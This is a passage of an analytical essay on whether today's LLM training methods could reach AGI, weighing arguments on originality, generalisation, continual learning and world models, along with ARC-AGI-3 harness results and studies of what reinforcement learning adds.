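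Training, by contrast, rewards an LLM for single tasks, most of them short. Developers also test changes in small training runs before they pay for a large one, so they mainly fix the problems that small runs reveal. This gives them much faster feedback than evolution had, but Benson-Tilsen expects it to produce an odd balance of abilities, and Demski agrees. They expect AI to do well where success is quick and easy to score, and badly where it is slow and hard to judge.

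Today's learning methods can now handle more than very short jobs. By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks. But a program can check software, so this is weak evidence about whether the methods can handle slow work that nobody knows how to score.

Benson-Tilsen thinks LLMs mainly lack originality, the ability to form an idea oneself instead of copying it. He thinks an LLM's concepts are fixed and partial. The model can combine them in new ways but can't reshape them to suit a new setting as people do, so it will miss some analogies that people could easily make.

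Benson-Tilsen doubts that LLMs will learn the habits of original thinking from human writing, because the writing leaves most of those habits out. A mathematician publishes a proof without the false starts, the momentary hunches, or the combinations of ideas that didn't work. A few, such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, did write about how mathematicians think, but they couldn't observe most of what their own minds were doing. Published work therefore gives a model conclusions without the process that produced them.

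Demski agrees that a larger text predictor won't turn into a simulation of its authors' brains, but sees no reason to think the missing part is so alien to LLMs that it will take decades to learn. Demski's "double crux", a question whose answer should change both their minds, is whether near-term networks can represent the important parts of thinking and whether near-term training data will contain enough of those parts for the networks to learn them.

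Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks answers part of the objection about data, because the model generates its own false starts and doesn't need human records of them. But this training can only select among approaches that the model already tries occasionally, and only where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded.

### Is human knowledge a ceiling?

Demski first argued that GPT-2 wrote roughly like a middle-school pupil and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in every subject at once, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would be no coincidence, since LLMs learn from human writing. Demski conceded that this defeats the argument as stated.

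Demski's better argument, which has turned out to be correct in mathematics, was that checkable tasks raise the ceiling to whatever a program can confirm. A mathematician guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, but no human had proved it, so no text contained a proof.

For other subjects, Demski borrowed the idea of the "deductive closure" of human knowledge from someone at their live debate. It consists of everything that follows by valid reasoning from what people already know. In 1986, for example, the information scientist Don Swanson noticed a link between two groups of medical papers. One reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, and the other that people with Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, have unusually viscous blood. Together they suggested fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's, which neither group had proposed. An LLM that had read everything might make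 thousands of such connections. The "inductive closure" adds general rules inferred from examples, then whatever follows from those rules, and so on.

The deductive closure of the usual axioms of mathematics already includes every theorem that anyone could prove from them, so a theorem's being in the closure doesn't show that a machine can find it. If there are ten possible inferences at each step, a proof of 20 steps is one of 10^20 sequences. Mathematicians find proofs by recognizing promising steps and inventing definitions that make long arguments short, which is the kind of originality in dispute. Demski expects that models will at some point have to invent such abstractions to get better at proving theorems, and that training will teach them to. This was a prediction in 2025, and the faulty proofs Demski was then getting from LLMs did not support it.

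#### The "connecting the dots" experiment

Demski's evidence that LLMs already have a little originality was an experiment by Treutlein and colleagues (2024), *Connecting the Dots*. They further trained an LLM on documents that each gave the distance between a known city and an unnamed one, identified only by a code number. No single document contained enough information to identify the unnamed city. Afterwards, the model could say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, without seeing the distances again or reasoning in writing.

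In another version, the documents contained inputs and outputs of an unknown mathematical function, and the model could then state the function's definition. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and when the hidden structure was complicated.

Benson-Tilsen objects that the model had already learned about Paris before the experiment and only attached a new label to what it had learned, just as a child who already understands chairs can learn the word "chair". He wants an explanation of how the child came to understand chairs. This sounded to Demski like redefining creativity as whatever AI hasn't done yet.

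Benson-Tilsen's reading of the city result is the better one. The functions are less clear, because a model may have to combine several familiar operations to describe one. The experiment does show that training can lead a model to a conclusion that no single document contains, which is a modest form of induction. A test of originality would need a hidden structure for which the model has no ready-made concept. Performance fell as the structures became more complicated, which is a reason to expect such a test to be hard.

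### Learning from as little as a child

The largest disclosed training sets contain 40 trillion tokens, roughly 300,000 times the number of words a child hears by age 13. Benson-Tilsen takes this as a sign that LLMs lack the ideas behind human learning.

Demski stopped believing this after reading about the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a 13-year-old has heard. Entrants changed the architecture slightly and trained on the same text many times. According to Demski, their models became about as competent as GPT-2, which was trained on several billion words. On the organisers' tests in 2023, the winning entries beat models trained on trillions of words.

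Benson-Tilsen replied, "Ok… so it does much worse, you're saying?", since GPT-2 was far behind the leading models of 2025. Demski's point was that the result contradicted the theory that transformers have to memorise many cases where a person learns one rule. If that theory were right, they shouldn't have reached even GPT-2's level on so little text. The entrants had small budgets, and a larger effort might get to GPT-4's level or beyond.

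The results are good evidence that, at least for language, much of the need for data comes from how developers choose to train. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the tests mostly covered grammar and short language tasks. A 13-year-old who has heard the same number of words, 100 million, can also learn a new card game in an afternoon. But the child has also had years of sight, touch and movement, so the comparison isn't equal. Extending the results from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is also a large extrapolation.

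Demski adds that bigger models usually learn more from each example, and compares the LLMs of 2025 with a parrot that has heard the whole internet. On this view, they generalise weakly because they are too small. That may be true, but a missing idea could also explain the weakness, so the weakness doesn't favour either side until someone trains a larger model.

### Repairing one gap at a time

At the live debate, an audience member objected that Demski had named a possible remedy for each shortcoming Benson-Tilsen raised, but should have expected further shortcomings that nobody had thought of yet. Demski replied that AI researchers can fail as often as they like. When a training run fails, they try something else, and they usually find out quickly whether it worked.

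This is a good reason to expect progress on any measurable shortcoming. Benson-Tilsen doubts that it applies to originality. Developers may raise scores on one benchmark after another without making the systems much more creative.

He is also wary of the labels people give to missing ideas, because the first working version of an idea is rarely its most powerful. People often say that AGI just needs some X, such as memory or self-play, and conclude that the gap has closed when someone publishes a version of X. In self-play, a program improves by playing against copies of itself. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess and Go this way, but the competition that drove evolution and the games that children invent for themselves contain much more structure than a match between two copies of a program.

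Unlimited attempts also take time. By Demski's count, companies had made a major change to their training methods about once every two years, which left room for only one or two more before LLMs would have to start speeding up the research themselves. Demski would also give artificial superintelligence no more than a 10% chance by July 2030 if the only change by then were training runs 568 times larger.

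Demski's original forecast seemed to imply 83% for P(S), but that figure makes sense only if "known methods" includes future training techniques that are about as big an advance as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. If the term covers only the techniques of 2025 and more computing power, Demski gave S little credence and was much closer to Benson-Tilsen than their forecasts suggest. They still disagree about how hard the next ideas are to find. Benson-Tilsen thinks most people never have an idea of the quality needed, while Demski thinks ordinary ingenuity and steady effort keep producing progress in AI.

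### Do models generalise too poorly?

Several researchers who built modern AI also think that something is missing. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*) that models generalise dramatically worse than people, which he called "a very fundamental thing". Calcalist quotes him as doubting that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) summarises his view of the field's history as an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling until 2025, and then another age of research with much bigger computers. During the age of scaling, he says, everyone started to do the same thing.

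Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and winner of the 2024 Turing Award, argues in Patel's *Richard Sutton* (September 2025) that gradient descent finds weights that solve the training problems, but if several solutions fit, nothing makes it choose one that will also work on new problems. Suppose a network has learned only that 2 becomes 4. It may have learned to double, to add two or to square, and for an input of 3 these rules give 6, 5 and 9. Sutton says that when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers kept adjusting it until it did.

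Gradient descent can favor some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. In 2018, Soudry and colleagues proved this for a simple case. When many straight lines would separate two groups of points, gradient descent on a standard error measure gradually approaches the line that leaves the widest gap on either side, which tends to classify new points better. Nobody has proved a comparable theorem for LLMs.

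Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defended the scaling view in Patel's *Dario Amodei*, from February 2026. His position goes back to "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. In it, he argued that the important factors are computing power, the quantity and breadth of data, the length of training, a goal that can keep driving improvement, and numerical techniques that keep a large training run stable, and that clever new methods matter very little.

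He recalls that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did not generalise well to other text, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, did. GPT-2 could even continue a list of house sizes and prices by roughly fitting a line to them, which nobody had trained it to do. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as developers extend it from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says performance on those tasks already rises with the logarithm of training. This progress is steady but expensive, because if ten times as much training adds ten points to a score, the next ten points require another tenfold increase.

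Amodei calls it a genuine puzzle that models need far more data than people, but thinks it probably doesn't matter. People start life with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a network starts with random weights. So he places training somewhere between evolution and a person's learning, and compares what a model picks up within a conversation to learning on the job.

The comparison helps explain why training takes so much data, but it also supports part of Benson-Tilsen's case. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information, so people can't inherit anything like the content of trillions of words, though they could inherit a very good way of learning. Benson-Tilsen thinks developers don't have this. For Amodei to be right, training must build an equivalent way of learning into the weights, and models must then learn efficiently from what they read in use.

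GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar puzzle games, with its weights fixed, is the best evidence that this can happen, although the games are small, closed worlds. That result came about a year after Sutskever and Sutton gave their interviews, and it fits badly with the claim that models must always generalise much worse than people.

Amodei himself is less sure about work that no program can check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He is 90% confident that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" will exist within ten years, and his hunch is that there is a roughly 50% chance it will arrive within one to three. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, mostly agrees with him about generalisation, but thinks developers can check more work than it seems, because many vague tasks consist of parts that a program can check.

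### Learning after training ends

Sutton's deeper objection is that LLMs learn what a person would say in a situation, whereas an animal learns by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting. He argued that text prediction has no goal in the world, so nothing makes one answer right and another wrong. Patel suggested that reinforcement learning on mathematics problems supplies a goal. Sutton accepted this for mathematics, where the rules are known in advance, but not for the physical world, whose workings a system has to discover.

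In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed, his former student, set out their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any mind that no training can prepare a system for all of it. A new employee, for example, becomes useful by learning about particular customers and colleagues, which nobody could have put into a training set. Sutton calls synthetic data (artificial training examples) "a big mistake" for the same reason. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echo, like a bat. Engineers would have to work out the problem themselves before they could simulate its flight, but they wouldn't have to if the drone learned from its own flights. When the interviewer replied that companies train self-driving cars largely in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers it took to build and correct the simulators.

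Amodei replied that models already learn from what they read while in use. A million tokens is days or weeks of reading for a person. A new programmer may need six months to understand a company's code, but a model can read the code at once. Patel objected that code is unusual, because nearly everything a programmer needs to know is written in it. Patel's video editors spend months learning what Patel and the audience like, and none of that is written in a file. Amodei thought longer contexts might deal with this, and saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. Amodei also expected most of the economic value to come without continual learning. Mowshowitz suggested having the model keep copious notes for six months, with as much human attention as a new editor gets.

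Sutton says of LLMs that "their weights never change." That is true in normal use, but it doesn't prove that LLMs can't learn. A processor's circuits don't change when it runs a program that learns, because the learning takes place in memory. An LLM might learn in a similar way by keeping notes. Experiments are needed to show how well this works over months of varied tasks, which is where the two sides' predictions differ most clearly.

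#### What a remedy would require

Changing the weights during use is technically easy, but the results are bad. Adjusting a whole network to fit one new example damages what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Cursor, which makes coding tools, partly avoids this by combining data from many users into each update of its autocomplete model. Javed counts this as continual learning, but the method can't teach one user's copy something that only that user needs.

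Sutton thinks the right algorithms can solve the problem. He would give every weight its own learning rate and have the network learn these rates too. Most weights would then barely move when a new example arrives, and only the relevant ones would change. He would also keep adding new units with random weights and retain those that prove useful, because ordinary training starts with random weights and gradually uses up the variety they provide.

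Dohare, Sutton and colleagues tested the second part, which they called "continual backpropagation", in *Nature* in 2024. They gave networks thousands of image-recognition tasks in sequence. Ordinary networks gradually lost the ability to learn new tasks, until they did about as badly as a much simpler linear model, while networks that received fresh units kept learning. The experiment tested the ability to keep learning, not the ability to remember old tasks, and a system that improves at a job needs both.

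In 2026 Sutton and Javed founded a company, Oak Lab, to combine the two parts. Javed doesn't expect the algorithms to work on an existing LLM, because a network has to learn its learning rates from the beginning, so developers would have to train a new model from scratch. If he is right, the substrate for continual learning doesn't yet exist in the model sense. Whether it exists in the method sense is harder to judge. The new procedure would keep neural networks and gradient descent, so an advocate could call it a refinement of existing methods, but Javed says the gap is algorithmic.

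### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, thinks language is the wrong place to start. The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports that he expects LLMs to become even more useful for writing code but says they are "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all". He argues that they have no lasting memory of their experiences and no grounding in physical reality. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, July 2026) reports that he still considered them a dead end.

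He wants to build world models, which predict what will happen next and what an action would cause. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *AMI Labs ou l’ambition d’une IA qui comprend le monde* explains the architecture he favours, called JEPA. A typical generative model learns to reconstruct a scene in detail. In a video of a glass falling off a table, it would have to predict the position of every splinter, which is hopeless. JEPA first turns the scene into an abstract description and predicts only the next description, which might include that the glass is broken but not where each piece lands. This lets the system use its capacity for things that are both important and predictable.

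His company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, planned to begin with research, and gave no date for its first world model. Nobody outside the company can yet compare its approach with LLMs on a broad range of tasks. Techniques de l'Ingénieur also noted that the company softened its tone at the launch, presenting world models as a complement to LLMs for tasks that involve video, three-dimensional spaces and physical actions.

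Whether LLMs already have world models depends partly on what the term means. Patel thinks they must, because they predict so much text about the world so well. Sutton answers that they predict what a person would say, and that a real world model would change when events differed from its predictions. An LLM can predict from a description that a glass will break, but that doesn't mean it could catch one. LeCun's objection is therefore most persuasive about robots, and AGI could match people at most desk work without being good at physical tasks.

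These three critics are unusually well qualified, and Sutton's warnings about methods that depend on human knowledge have often been right. But they disagree about what is missing. Sutton wants systems that learn from reward and experience, LeCun wants systems that predict in an abstract space, and Sutskever has not published the principle he is looking for. Each also has a company whose value depends on LLMs being insufficient, just as the value of Amodei's company depends on LLMs being sufficient. Their agreement that something is missing makes S less likely to be true, but by less than if all three had independently found the same gap.

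### What can a theorem settle?

Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a kind of machine will never solve a certain problem, however much training it gets. For transformers, the best-known limits apply to a single pass through the model's fixed sequence of layers, which produces one token.

Suppose a transformer must read a list of instructions, each of which swaps two cups in a row of five, and give the final order. If it has 100 layers, it can do a lot of work in parallel within each layer, but only 100 layers of work in sequence. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer of fixed depth and realistic numerical precision can compute only what a certain class of shallow circuits can. If a widely believed conjecture about those circuits is true, no such transformer can solve the cup problem in one pass for lists of every length.

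The problem becomes easy if the model can write down intermediate steps. It records the order of the cups after each swap, so each step depends only on the current order, one of 120, and the next swap, one of 10. A small network can store all 1,200 combinations. In a later paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time, if the number of steps they may write grows polynomially with the length of the problem. Problems that can be solved in polynomial time are usually considered tractable.

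So the limit on a single pass is no obstacle to AGI for a model that reasons in writing. But the second theorem is about what some setting of the weights could compute, and training may never find that setting. Benson-Tilsen raised the same objection to a hypothetical argument that a large enough network must contain a circuit for general intelligence. He replied that it may well contain one, but developers get whichever circuit their training procedure arrives at, which need not be the best one possible.

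In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij and colleagues (2024) imagined an engineer who can use any learning method and as many samples of human behaviour as needed, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program of limited size that behaves like a person in new situations at least slightly more often than chance. The researchers claimed to prove that no method can do this in a feasible amount of time.

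Their proof works by reduction, which means showing that a solution to one problem would also solve another that experts believe to be intractable. The second problem is to decide, given a source of examples, whether a short program fits them perfectly or no program of a certain size does noticeably better than chance. If the engineer had a fast learning method, one could run it on the examples and test the resulting program. If that program beat chance, the first possibility would be true. But a fast way to decide this would also provide fast methods for thousands of famous problems that almost nobody expects to have one. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that the engineer's method can't exist.

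Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found that the intractability proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof relies on a decision problem that is hard because its examples can come from any source, including one designed to hide its pattern. Human behaviour is a particular source, and the proof doesn't show that it is hard to learn from. Similarly, learning to predict the output of a good cipher is intractable as far as anyone knows, but that doesn't make it intractable to learn to predict English, which LLMs do well.

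Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing the proof. Someone would have to define "human-like" behaviour precisely enough to prove that it is hard to learn, and would have to account for every real learning method favouring some patterns over others. A method that happens to favour the patterns found in human behaviour may succeed where a method that favours none would fail. In addition, the engineer in the theorem has to reproduce human behaviour, while an AGI has to do what capable people can do and may do it in quite different ways. Even a repaired proof would therefore leave P(S) almost unchanged unless it also ruled out those other ways.

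## Do trained models hold abilities that are not being used?

Training may fail to find the best possible circuit and still give a model more ability than its users have ever drawn out. If "substrate" means trained models, the claim that it already exists depends on how much more. Researchers can test this by changing only the prompt or the harness and measuring how much the model's performance improves.

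### A store of patterns and a layer of control

In *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2026), Edward Chang, a computer scientist at Stanford University, accepts much of LeCun's diagnosis of LLMs but not his conclusion that they are a dead end. Chang uses the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. He thinks an LLM is entirely System 1, a huge store of patterns, and that neither scale nor reinforcement learning will change this. But he considers LLMs a necessary substrate for AGI, because deliberate thought needs patterns to work with. He compares critics of LLMs to people who cast a net without bait, catch the most common fish and blame the ocean. He thinks the missing part is a coordination layer on top of the LLM.

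The layer has four levels. Suppose a hospital asks an LLM why patients on one ward keep falling.

1. Semantic anchoring selects the relevant patterns. The prompt contains the ward's records and a few solved cases, so the model doesn't fall back on general advice about wet floors.
2. Trace–answer verification checks whether the model's written reasoning supports its conclusion, and makes it try again if not.
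3. Persistence stores each conclusion with the reasons for it, so the system can return to an earlier point when a new record contradicts one.
4. Governance coordinates several models and decides when to report an answer, revise it or decline to give one.

For the first level, Chang proposes a formula for how strongly a prompt ties a model to a rule:

score = ρ − d − γ log k.

Here k is the number of examples in the prompt. The support, ρ, is how strongly the examples indicate the rule, which he estimates from how often repeated runs agree. The mismatch, d, is how much the answers change when someone rewords the prompt, and γ sets the penalty for adding examples. The model follows the rule in the examples if that rule scores higher than the habit the model acquired in training.

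In his simplest experiment, Chang first asked the models "What is 8 minus 3?", and all of them answered correctly. He then put two worked examples before the question, 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7, which are correct only if the minus sign means "plus". GPT-4 and three other models of about the same age now answered 11, while the weaker GPT-3.5 still answered 5. When Chang replaced the minus sign with an unfamiliar symbol, GPT-3.5 also answered 11, because it had not already learned a different meaning for that symbol.

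The formula accounts for this, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the habit of subtracting scores 1, d is 0.5 and γ is 0.2. If one example gives a support of 1.2, the new rule scores 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, so the model still subtracts and answers 5. If two examples raise the support to 2, the new rule scores 2 − 0.5 − 0.14 = 1.36, and the answer changes to 11. With a thousand examples, the support might rise only to 2.2. The new rule would then score 2.2 − 0.5 − 1.38 = 0.32, and the model would go back to subtracting.

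In Chang's tests, GPT-4 followed such redefinitions 45% of the time after one example, 92% after two and 100% after eight. This fits the rise the formula predicts, but the tests stop at eight examples, so they don't show the predicted fall. Chang calls the framework descriptive, not a way to calculate predictions.

Two lines of text can therefore switch a model from one rule to another without changing its weights. But GPT-4 could already add. In another test, the examples were 33 − 27 = 60 and 11 − 9 = 20, which fit both "add the numbers" and "subtract, then multiply by ten". Asked for 15 − 8, two models answered 23 and two answered 70. Each model selected a rule it already had, so the test did not require learning a new one.

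#### Checking the answers

Chang's evidence for the second level comes from 100 mathematics problems with false hints. GPT-3.5 never adopted the hint, GPT-4o adopted it 4.2% of the time, and the much stronger GPT-5.1 adopted it 11.4% of the time. Chang attributes this to a stronger model's ability to construct a better justification for a wrong answer. He then added a separate judge, which looked for contradictions between the reasoning and the answer without knowing the solution. With the judge, GPT-5.1 adopted no false hints but rejected 12% of the correct ones.

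He concludes that the right answer was already in the model. The paper's figures support this less well than he suggests, because the written reasoning had reached the right answer in only 11.4% of failures. The overall failure rate is also given as 11.4%, so one of the two figures may be a mistake. If both are correct, a judge would have found no right answer in most of the failures and could only have asked for another attempt.

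Chang also makes a testable prediction. On questions about what people observed, such as whether patients who took a drug recovered more often, leading models score at least 96% on a measure of safe judgement. On questions about what would have happened otherwise, such as whether one patient would have recovered without the drug, GPT-4-Turbo scores 75% and the newer GPT-5.2 only 20%. Chang predicts that scale and reinforcement learning alone will never bring a model's scores on the two kinds of question within ten points of each other. A single model that closed the gap that far without an outside layer would prove him wrong.

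These experiments all concern errors on tasks the models could nearly do. None required a model to learn a job or form a concept, and Chang accepts that no prompt can anchor a pattern the model never learned. The experiments therefore do not address Benson-Tilsen's objection about originality.

These studies also can't show that an LLM is *necessary*, because they all start with one. At least some abstract puzzles can be solved without an LLM. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a network with 7 million parameters and no pretraining that solved 45% of the original ARC-AGI puzzles and 8% of the harder second set. Another network, with 76,000 parameters (GPT-3 has more than two million times as many), learned only from the puzzle it was solving and solved 20% of the original set.

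### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 provides a bigger experiment, because ARC Prize has tested many models with one harness and some of them with two. It consists of 135 small handmade games. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the player gets no instructions and has to explore, guess the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan a series of moves. The games avoid language and rely only on basic ideas such as objects and counting. In one, a button turns a bucket, another dips it in paint, and the player has to realise that the aim is to reproduce a pattern in the corner.

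At least two people with no special training were able to complete each game. A model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with a human baseline. According to The Decoder, a news site, the formula divides the baseline by the model's number of moves and squares the result. If the baseline for a level is 20 moves, a model that needs 40 gets 25% for the level, and one that needs 200 gets 1%. A model can therefore complete levels slowly and still score close to zero, and halving its number of moves can quadruple its score.

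An ordinary player would also score well below 100%. The Decoder reports that the baseline is the second-best of ten people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

The official scores come from a "semi-private" set of 55 games that ARC Prize doesn't publish but has to send to the companies' servers during a test. The December results come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on that year's competition.

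| Model | Time of test or report (2026) | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | 0.18% | — |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1 June | 1.5% | — |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the public games |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | — |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
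| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | — |

#### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could finish a Pokémon game but scored only 7.8% here. Its researchers read the logs and found that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, so the model began to lose its past moves.

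OpenAI turned on two settings that it already used in its products. One kept the reasoning from earlier moves, and the other summarised old material instead of dropping it. With both on, the model scored 38.3% on the 25 public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote a sixth as much text.

This makes ARC Prize's earlier explanation of GPT-5.5's failures less certain. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that both models identified what individual buttons did but failed to build a correct theory of the game. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory. It finished the first level of one game in 37 moves while misunderstanding what a click did, then made the same mistake in the next level and never recovered. GPT-5.5 often named the right idea without committing to it, and kept comparing the games to Tetris, Pong and other familiar games. A model that loses its reasoning after each move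 might well behave this way even if it could keep to a theory under better conditions.

#### Did the standard harness change too?

The system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives, changed at least once. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a new version that explicitly invited the model to carry notes forward. ARC Prize did not retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000. The dates suggest that the spring scores of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 came from the old prompt, so some of the rise from below 0.5% to Opus 4.8's 1.5% may be due to the new prompt rather than the model.

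It is harder to tell whether anything else changed between July and September. ARC Prize's testing policy now describes a standard harness that lets a model keep the notes it chooses throughout a game, whereas in OpenAI's July account old messages disappear. Both descriptions could fit the same software if the model copied its notes into each new message. The human baseline is also described differently. ARC Prize's September report uses the median player who completed a level rather than the second-best of ten, and the median is easier to match.

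None of these uncertainties is large enough to explain the later improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. The harness probably explains little of that 55-point gain, which came in about two months.

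#### How much each change contributed

Astra scored 63% with the standard harness and 37 points higher with the one that keeps its reasoning. Sol, a weaker model, scored 38% with its reasoning kept, so OpenAI needed both the better model and the kept reasoning to get close to 100%. This comparison is approximate because Sol's score is from the public games, which ARC Prize considers harder than the semi-private ones, though Sol did better on the public games.

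The extra 37 points did not come from more computation. ARC Prize paid $26,098 for Astra's best run with the standard harness and $18,817 for the run that scored 99.9% with the second harness. On the games that Astra solved with both, it used about half as many tokens with the second. By contrast, a harness from the company Poetiq, which Chollet and colleagues tested on ARC-AGI-2, had Gemini 3 Pro revise its solutions repeatedly. This raised the model's score from 31% to 54%, but the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31.

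ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move. With the standard harness, the score rose from 17.5% at the "low" setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the other harness, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including "none". A model told not to reason should leave little reasoning to keep, so much of the other harness's benefit probably comes from how it preserves and summarises the rest of the conversation.

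#### Whose ability is it?

A harness can also contain the solution. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 used a harness that people had built for one game, and scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The people who wrote the harness had done the difficult part. OpenAI's settings contain nothing about the games, and any customer can turn them on. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet likewise rules out harnesses that include knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings if testers report them and the cost.

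Astra's ability to learn these games was therefore in its weights, and the standard harness hid part of it. This is strong evidence for the model sense in such games, but weaker evidence that people are overlooking a large reserve of ability in general. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and the company's coding product already let them do so, so the harness affected a test score more than anyone's work.

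ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other to measure what a model can do with the memory features its provider designed for it. It believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which no model had done by December. It nevertheless calls Astra a step change. Before the launch, it had expected AI to keep needing more moves than people even after it could finish the games, but Astra needed 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline.

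The results support one part of Chang's argument particularly well, because the change that helped Astra most was a form of persistence, his third level. But the results also count against his view that control has to come from outside the model. With the standard harness, which is minimal, the model decides what to write down, and Astra invented a compact shorthand with entries such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west". The best score with this harness rose from 30.2% in July to 81.2% in December. Training seems to have taught the models to do some of the remembering and checking that Chang assigns to a separate layer.

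### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

That raises the question of what training contributes. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks might give a model abilities it never had, or it might make the model do reliably what it could already do once in a while. Researchers try to distinguish these with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. (This k counts attempts, not examples.) If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, then

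pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem in 2% of single attempts (pass@1), its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 1 − 0.98^256, or 99.4%.

Training can raise pass@1, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, while lowering pass@256, the chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them in 90% of attempts and never solves the other, because it no longer uses the approach that used to work. Average pass@1 rises from 2% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 99.4% to 50%.

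*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared Qwen and Llama models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. The tests covered mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. The original models could also solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly made models more likely to use reasoning they already had. By contrast, training a smaller model on solutions written by a stronger one did extend what it could solve.

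Some of the rare successes could be lucky guesses. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, as in one of the contests Yue and colleagues used, random guessing has a 23% chance of hitting it within 256 attempts. They therefore read the reasoning behind some of these successes, and most of it was sound. The same pattern also appeared in programming tasks, where correct answers are much harder to guess.

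#### Longer training and combined skills

Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied in *ProRL* (2025) that such experiments stop too early and train on too few kinds of task. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science questions, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some puzzles that the original failed however many attempts it got. The gains were largest on tasks where the original had been weakest. On several mathematics tests where the original was already strong, pass@k at high k stayed flat or fell, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

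So reinforcement learning can enable a small model to solve problems that it previously could not solve even with repeated sampling. But the model's developers had already trained it on the reasoning of a much larger model, so it was not a pure text predictor at the start. Some of the abilities that looked new may already have been present but too weak to show up in a few hundred attempts.

Yuan and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude that possibility in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They invented operations on strings of letters, gave them meaningless names, and taught a model each operation separately. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to apply two operations in a row. The model also improved at longer chains, which it had never practised. Training it to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not produce this improvement. The model already knew each operation,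 but it had acquired a general skill of combining them.

#### When reliability becomes an ability

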